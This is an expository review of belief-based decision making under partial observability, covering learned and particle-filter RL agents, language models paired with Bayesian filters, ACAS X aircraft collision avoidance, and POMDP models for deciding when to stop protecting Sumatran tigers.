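average difference ≤ [r + Rmax u + γ Rmax (m + u)/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

Here u is the error of the learned belief update, r combines the errors in rewards, and m combines the errors in transitions and observations. With Rmax = 1 and γ = 0.95, values can range from −20 to 20, and a u of 0.01 alone adds 4 to the bound. In practice the agent minimises a Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of u, so the guarantee applies only as that divergence approaches zero.

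Avalos and colleagues compared the agent with a recurrent network and an earlier belief-learning method, using five runs of each. In a task that requires naming the suit of the card shown eight steps earlier, only the new agent learned to remember that far back. In a version of Space Invaders that hides which way the aliens move, it earned the highest reward. In a pole-balancing task with hidden velocities, where remembering the previous observation is enough, the recurrent network learned faster than the new agent, but both reached the same final reward.

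### Particle filters in deep reinforcement learning

*From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (Tan and Xu, 2026) describes an agent that doesn't need the true states. It estimates the transition model T and observation model O by maximum likelihood from its own history, tracks the state with a particle filter that uses those estimates, and plans d steps ahead. Beyond that depth, it uses the QMDP approximation, which values each action as if the agent would see the true state from the next step on.

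They bound the agent's regret by the sum of four terms. To check these terms, they change one setting at a time in a tiger problem where the discount factor γ is 0.8 and the tiger sometimes moves.

| Source of loss | Growth of the bound over N steps | Error in the tiger test |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the model, exploring | N^(3/4) | Cumulative error grew as N^0.57 |
| J particles | N / J^(1/(2κ)) | Fell from 0.144 to 0.012 as J rose from 8 to 512 |
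| M simulated futures per decision | N / √M | Fell from 0.171 to 0.015 as M rose from 4 to 512 |
| Planning depth d | N γ^(d+1) | Fell from 0.314 to 0.022 as d rose from 0 to 12 |

The last three terms grow in proportion to N, so with a fixed amount of computation, the bound on the loss per step never reaches zero. The particle term is also extremely loose. Its exponent κ depends on γ and on how much the probability of an observation varies, and is about 19 in this test by Tan and Xu's formula. Halving the particle term would therefore take more than 100 billion times as many particles, but in the test, using 64 times as many cut the error to a twelfth.

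The theorem also requires every observation to have some minimum probability in every state, and T to be random enough that the filter's errors fade over time. The standard tiger problem does not meet the second requirement.

Tan and Xu's deep-learning experiments satisfy almost none of these assumptions and use d = 0, so the agent relies entirely on QMDP, an approximation that assigns no value to gathering information. QMDP still gives the right rule in the standard tiger problem, because listening happens to carry the smallest penalty of any alternative to opening a door. But if the agent could also wait without penalty, QMDP would make it wait forever.

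They tested simulated walking robots with either positions or velocities hidden. Early in training, the agent generally did about as well as recurrent networks. On the Ant robot, it learned quickly but its policy later collapsed. After they corrected the training settings, mainly by updating the policy less often, its average return late in training was 893 with positions hidden and 822 with velocities hidden, compared with −396 and −518 before. On the HalfCheetah robot, the agent did well with velocities hidden but struggled with positions hidden. They attribute the difficulty to errors in the learned model. These results show that the method can work with learned dynamics, but the theorem can't explain when it will.

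### Giving a language model an external filter

A language model that acts as an agent usually reads a growing log of its actions and observations. *Belief-State Engine* replaces the log with a belief. A separate program runs Bayes' rule with a given T and O, and at each step the model sees only the resulting probabilities and a fixed description of the task.

Chattopadhayay and Halder, who designed the system, tested it with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 40 runs each of the tiger problem and a simulated network attack. They compared the system with a model that sees only the latest observation and with one that keeps its belief as written text.

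| Agent | Tiger: right door | Tiger: mean return | Attack: mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 32 of 40 | −12.0 | −5.4 |
| Belief as written text | 32 of 40 | −12.0 | 7.9 |
| External Bayesian filter | 38 of 40 | 3.1 | −2.8 |

In the tiger problem, both comparison agents opened a door after a single sound every time. The agent with the filter listened 1.45 more times on average. Its prompt told it to maximise its expected immediate reward, which implies the optimal rule of waiting for a lead of two. An agent that followed this rule would pick the right door 97% of the time. But when Chattopadhayay and Halder ran the same agent again for another comparison, it was right in only 21 of 25 runs, with a mean return of −9.2. The model probably opened too early in some of those runs, although the belief it received was correct. In the attack task, the differences in return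 could easily be due to chance.

The abstract reports better returns in both tasks and a replication on an open model, but according to the results section, the attack task showed no clear gain in return and nobody ran the replication.

The filter had the correct T and O throughout. If the model is misspecified, Chattopadhayay and Halder write, "none of the guarantees survive". They planned a test with a wrong prior but did not run it. Their design could make a wrong O harder to notice. If the filter overestimates the accuracy of listening, the sounds will disagree with each other more often than it predicts, but the language model is not given a log of earlier sounds that would reveal this. The program flags observations that its model rules out, but the tiger problem has none.

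### How well language models update unaided

The case for an external filter depends on how well a language model can update by itself, and that ability has changed quickly. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared models' stated probabilities with exact Bayesian answers. In one task, a model identifies a protein from a series of experiments. The proteins, their properties and the experiments are all invented, so the model can't rely on remembered facts. Without step-by-step reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact answer and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could run code, they also closely approximated answers that have no exact formula.

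Such a model could write its own Bayesian filter, so arithmetic is no longer the main obstacle. But the protein's identity never changes, so the task leaves out the prediction step, where an agent needs the transition model T.

Performance is less reliable when the model has to supply the probabilities itself. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, found that inferring a hidden quantity more accurately did not reliably improve forecasts. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that, in repeated games, Llama 3.1 70B changed its beliefs by about the right amount in early rounds and by too little later.

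*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found the opposite error: every reasoning model it tested overreacted to new data. One of its measures can reveal overreaction from a record of the agent's beliefs, without the correct T and O. For a yes-or-no question, it compares the sum of the squared changes in the agent's belief b with the fall in its uncertainty b(1 − b). For a Bayesian with a correct model, the two are equal on average. If the tiger agent listens twice with an accuracy of 0.85 and assumes 0.85, both average 0.164. If it assumes 0.95 instead, the squared changes add up to 0.256 on average while its uncertainty falls by only 0.184, because it has to take back confident beliefs more often than its model predicts.

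Another approach uses the language model only to estimate likelihoods. In one version of the forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the model estimates how much more probable each piece of evidence is if the answer is yes than if it is no, and a program adds up the logarithms of these ratios. The program multiplies each logarithm by 0.35, so evidence the model rates at 4 to 1 counts as only 1.6 to 1. Such a discount limits the damage from overconfident ratios and from news stories that repeat each other, but it weakens good evidence by the same factor.

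### Language models that write T and O

A language model can also supply the whole POMDP. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026), the language model receives a description of the task, a format for writing down states, and ten demonstrations that show actions, observations and rewards but no hidden states. It writes the prior, T, O and R as a computer program. A particle filter runs each candidate program on the demonstrations and scores how well it explains the observations, and the language model revises the code in response to the program's failures. The agent then uses the best program to update its belief and plan.

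Unlike the log-likelihood, the score does little to penalise a vague T, because it averages ln O(o|s',a) over the belief after the update, which is already weighted towards states that fit the observation. Suppose one candidate program correctly predicts a robot's next cell, and another spreads its prediction evenly over 100 cells with different views. The second program gives the actual view a probability of 1%, which would lower its log-likelihood by 4.6. But after the update its belief is concentrated on the matching cell, so both programs get nearly the same score.

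The method still learns from very little data. In small grid worlds, it did about as well as a similar method that is given the hidden states during learning, and after three episodes it was competitive with conventional reinforcement learning agents trained for 1,000. The revisions were essential, since a single attempt at writing the program won 8% of episodes in a grid with lava and 5% in one with four rooms, compared with 83% and 80% for the full method.

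Six and colleagues also report a failure in a task called Block, where a gripper moves along a row of stacks and sees only the one below it. The agent won 60% of episodes with the learned model, compared with 97% with the correct model and the same filter and planner. They traced the learned model's errors to what happens when the gripper tries to move past the end of the row. The demonstrations left this unclear, so the language model had to guess, and later experience did not reliably correct the guess. When they sent the same request 50 times, 36% of the replies contained an exactly correct model.

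Because the model is a program, they could find the faulty rule by reading the code. A designer worried about the end of the row could also have added a demonstration of that case.

### When the world departs from the training data

A neural network's equivalent of T and O is spread across its weights, so an engineer can't look up the sensor accuracy built into it. Suppose the Mess3 transformer runs in a world where only 60% of symbols match the state, instead of the 85% in training. If it has learned only its training process, it will still assign a probability of 0.97 to state A after two As, instead of the correct 0.79. The linear map won't reveal the error, because the researchers fitted it to beliefs that were correct for the training process. To fit a new one, they would need the new T and O.

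The guarantees for learned updates are also weakest for rare histories. Avalos and colleagues' bound is an average over the histories that the agent's own policy produces, so it permits large errors in rare ones. Another of their theorems shows that histories with similar learned beliefs have similar values, but its bound divides the error terms by the probability of each history. For a history with a probability of one in a million, that bound is useless unless the errors are tiny.

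A pretrained language model can adapt by inferring a new process from its context, but in Balcells and colleagues' experiments this took thousands of letters, and the encoded beliefs were less accurate at the start. The experiments did not include a process that changes partway through. After such a change, the old letters would still be in the context and could mislead the model, just as old counts mislead an agent whose microphone has deteriorated.

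A network that predicts has an advantage over an ordinary filter because it outputs its forecasts, which anyone can compare with what happens. In the Mess3 example, it predicts that a symbol will repeat 67% of the time, but the symbol repeats 42% of the time, and about 50 symbols would be enough to expose the difference. A network that outputs only actions doesn't allow this check.

An engineer can't tell from the repeat rate which part of the model is wrong. The rate would also be 42% if symbols were still 85% accurate but the state stayed the same only 48% of the time, instead of 90%. If the model used explicit tables, she could fit each explanation to a longer record and correct the table that was wrong. She would have to retrain a network on new data.

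## Belief-based systems in practical use

In practice, designers don't know the true T and O, so they estimate them from whatever records exist and can check the estimates only indirectly. Two of the better-documented applications are aircraft collision avoidance, where a new measurement arrives every second, and the protection of rare animals, where years can pass without a sighting.

### Avoiding collisions in the air

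Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. TCAS extrapolates a single estimate of the other aircraft's path instead of maintaining a belief, and it assumes that pilots follow its instructions. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. One pilot had followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was telling him to climb. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, write that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its instruction to the other aircraft, but its rules didn't allow this. Several other safeguards had also failed, but the collision is a documented case of a wrong transition model T doing harm in operation.

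The planned replacement, ACAS X, does keep a belief. The hidden state is the aircraft's positions and velocities, and the observations are sensor readings, such as those from transponders, which give accurate ranges but poor bearings. ACAS X represents its belief as a set of weighted samples, much like a particle filter. T describes how aircraft move and how pilots respond, and O describes the sensor errors. R gives a large penalty for a near collision and small penalties for alerting the pilots, reversing an instruction or demanding a steeper climb.

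Earlier work on the method optimised for pilots who always comply with alerts. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that this can reduce safety when real pilots don't comply, and they use a probabilistic model of pilot response instead. For example, if the model assumes that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond, the planner never alerts them in the last five seconds before a collision, because an alert that late has no effect in the model. The model for ACAS X assigns some probability to many different delays.

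A computer solves the planning problem in advance, in about ten minutes, and stores the result in a table that the aircraft consults every second. The table comes from a fully observed MDP with up to 10 million states, and the belief only determines which entries the aircraft looks up. This is close to the QMDP approximation that Tan and Xu use, so the planner assigns no value to the information an instruction might reveal about the other aircraft's position.

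The designers tested the table on more detailed models than the one they had optimised it for, which gave them a chance to catch errors in T. They used four kinds of test:

- replays of over 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had alerted
- millions of simulated encounters from a model fitted to nine months of US radar data
- simulations of particular procedures, such as approaches to parallel runways
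- stress tests with unlikely but difficult encounters

Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) report in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* that near collisions were 1.48% as frequent with ACAS X as with no system, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. A year earlier, Kochenderfer and colleagues had put the TCAS figure at 9.0%, and most of that change probably comes from the simulations. The relative improvement of ACAS X over TCAS is therefore more trustworthy than either of the 2013 percentages.

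ACAS X also issued 59% fewer alerts than TCAS according to the abstract, and 50% fewer according to the results section. The comparison somewhat favors ACAS X because it uses only recorded encounters in which TCAS had alerted, which leaves out any encounters in which only ACAS X would alert.

Both papers predate the first flight test, which the US aviation authority had scheduled for August 2013. They describe a prototype in simulation, and neither traces a failure in service to a wrong belief model. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, an undated page from a computing centre, mentions billions of simulated flight hours since then. More hours reduce sampling error, but the results still depend on the simulator's assumptions about pilots.

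### Costs that make up for a wrong model

Holland and colleagues spent fifteen months adjusting R. They computed a table, ran the tests, raised or added penalties where the behaviour was poor, and repeated this nine times. The first table reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. They raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal in the same encounter infinite. The final table reversed about two-thirds less often than TCAS.

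A penalty of this kind in R can compensate for an effect that T omits. Holland and colleagues note that a reversal may confuse pilots and make them reluctant to obey. Suppose the penalty for a collision is 10,000, and under the planner's model a reversal lowers the chance of one from 3% to 2%, which reduces the expected penalty by 100. If pilots' hesitation would actually raise the chance to 3.5%, the reversal does harm. The planner will still correctly avoid it, despite the wrong T, if R includes a penalty of more than 100 for a reversal.

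But that penalty now combines the annoyance, the pilots' loss of trust and a risk of collision that T should have included, so it no longer measures how bad a reversal is in itself. Readers therefore can't use the ratio of penalties in the table to calculate how many unnecessary alerts the designers would accept to prevent a collision. The penalty is also the same whether or not the pilot would hesitate, so it will block some useful reversals.

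Compensating for an error in the model can also become harmful once the error is gone. In the two-door problem, the agent's exaggerated penalty cancelled out its overconfidence. If an engineer then improves the agent's hearing to the assumed 85%, only the exaggerated penalty remains, and the agent listens for too long. ACAS X is meant to accept new sensors, but Holland and colleagues tuned its costs with the existing transponders. Better sensors should help, but they may need different costs.

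Tuning also cannot make a system distinguish between situations that its state represents identically. In the 2012 tests, ACAS X gave 10,363 alerts during approaches to parallel runways, compared with 7,580 for TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues attribute the extra alerts to the optimisation model, which did not include such approaches. A larger penalty for alerts would have reduced their number, but it would also have suppressed alerts in real conflicts that looked the same to the system. The designers instead made a separate table for these approaches, which the system applies to an aircraft that the user selects.

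### When to give up on a tiger

Conservation managers often don't know whether a rare species still lives in an area. Chadès, McDonald-Madden and colleagues, in *When to stop managing or surveying cryptic threatened species*, treated this as a POMDP in 2008. Their example was the Sumatran tiger, a real animal with no connection to the two doors. The hidden state is whether a local population survives. Each year, managers can protect it, survey it or do nothing. Chadès, Pascal and colleagues (2021), in *A primer on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs)*, list the numbers:

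| Action | Chance that a surviving population dies out that year | Chance of seeing tigers if they survive | Reward if they survive | Reward if extinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manage | 5.8% | 1% | 156 | −19 |
| Survey | 10% | 78% | 164 | −11 |
| Do nothing | 10% | 1% | 175 | 0 |

The model assumes that an extinct population never returns and that there are no false sightings of tigers. The reward R is the income the tigers attract, for example through visitors' fees, minus the cost of the action.

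In *Allocating conservation resources between areas where persistence of a species is uncertain*, McDonald-Madden, Chadès and colleagues (2011) explain how they estimated the probability that a survey detects a tiger. A survey covers 50 of 500 points, and about 30 female tigers live in the area, so there is a 6% chance of a tiger near any given point. A surveyor detects a nearby tiger half the time, which gives a 3% chance of detection at each point. The chance of at least one detection across the 50 points is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%.

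The extinction risks are based on less evidence. They come from a population model that relates extinction over 50 years to the number of tigers poached, and from a curve, fitted to that model and to cost data, that relates the risk to spending. In the 2011 study, the annual risk under management is 0.33% when the full budget is split between two populations; in the earlier model, it is 5.8%. The two set-ups differ, but over 50 years these figures imply extinction risks of 15% and 95%.

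With the numbers in the table and a discount factor of 0.95, the optimal rule is to manage for ten years after the last sighting, survey for two, and then stop. After ten years of management without a sighting, the belief that tigers survive is 53%. One survey that finds no tigers lowers it to 17%, and a second lowers it to 4%. The next table shows the best rule of the same form when one number changes.

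| Change | Years of managing | Years of surveying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 |
| A survey detects surviving tigers 26% of the time | 15 | 1 |
| Management lowers the annual extinction risk to 3% | 23 | 3 |
| Income from the tigers is half as large | 5 | 0 |

Chadès told the University of Queensland (2008) that managers should probably give up on a site after seven or more years without finding the species. The table suggests that managers should recalculate a figure like this before applying it to another site.

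McDonald-Madden and colleagues find that advice for two populations also depends on the budget. With the current budget, managers should abandon a population once their belief that it survives falls below 0.5%. With a third less money, they should stop protecting one when that belief falls below about 10%. The study reports that ignoring imperfect detection can reduce performance by up to 90%. The 90% figure comes from a comparison with a manager who assumes the tigers are extinct after any year without a sighting, even though a manager who isn't surveying sees surviving tigers only 1% of the time. Few real managers would make that assumption so quickly. The simulations used the same T and O as the planner, so they show the benefit of keeping a belief when the model is right.

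The model is more likely to be wrong about the number of tigers. The 2008 paper points out that threatened species become harder to detect as they decline, but its model has only one state for all surviving populations. If five females remain instead of 30, the same survey detects tigers 22% of the time. After ten years of management and two surveys that found no tigers, the correct belief that tigers survive would be about 32%, but the managers would give up because their belief would be 4%. Adding a "nearly extinct" state would fix this, but it would need its own extinction and detection probabilities, and data are scarcest for very small populations.

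All of this advice was computed in papers, so it provides no record of failures in the field. The method has come closer to use in Australia. Chadès and colleagues describe a web application built to help managers in New South Wales decide when to stop protecting or surveying a species. The Applied Ecologist's *Making optimal adaptive management accessible to everyone* (2022) describes a separate application, for problems in which the effects of management are uncertain. Experts can change the numbers in that model to check their intuition. This can catch a typing error or an absurd assumption, but it is a poor check on numbers that came from the same expert's intuition.

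### Checking a model in use

An agent can check its model without knowing the true state. At each step, it records ln Pr(o|a,b), the logarithm of the probability it gave to what it then observed, and subtracts the average it expected, Σₒ Pr(o|a,b) ln Pr(o|a,b). If the model is correct, these differences average zero over time. A persistent negative average means that the observations are less probable under the model than they would be if the model were correct.

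For a sensor with Gaussian errors, the equivalent is to divide each squared prediction error by the variance the filter predicted, which should give an average of 1. Suppose a filter predicts a standard deviation of 50 feet for its errors in predicting altitude readings, but the actual figure is 100. The average will be about 4. With one reading per second, half a minute is enough to notice the problem, because the average of 30 readings from a correct model usually lies between 0.6 and 1.6.

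The same check is almost useless for the tigers. Under the model, ten years of management without a sighting has a probability of 93%. If the tigers were already extinct, the probability would be 100%. Such a record is consistent with nearly any assumption about extinction, so managers would have to survey more often just to test the model, which would mean less protection for the tigers.

Designers can also vary the model's parameters to see whether its advice changes before anyone acts on it. The Applied Ecologist describes an Australian case study in which the best strategy for protecting the long-footed potoroo, a small marsupial, from foxes stayed the same across the uncertainty considered, so more information would have been worth little. If the advice changes, designers can use robust planning or include the competing models in the hidden state. Chadès and colleagues describe the latter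 approach for the Gouldian finch, with four experts' models that each start with a probability of 25%.

Operators can also monitor the results of decisions. More than four years of US monitoring showed that most TCAS alerts occurred during normal, safe operations, and this finding guided the choice of costs for ACAS X. Checking forecasts against observations could not have revealed that problem, since a system can predict every aircraft's path correctly and still alert too often. Such checks also can't expose a model that predicts observations well but has the wrong hidden states.

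Model errors are hardest to find when they concern actions the system no longer takes. ACAS X never reverses an instruction twice in one encounter, so its flights will produce no data on how pilots would respond to a second reversal. Managers who give up on a tiger population stop surveying it, and under their own model they then have a 1% chance per year of seeing any tigers that remain.
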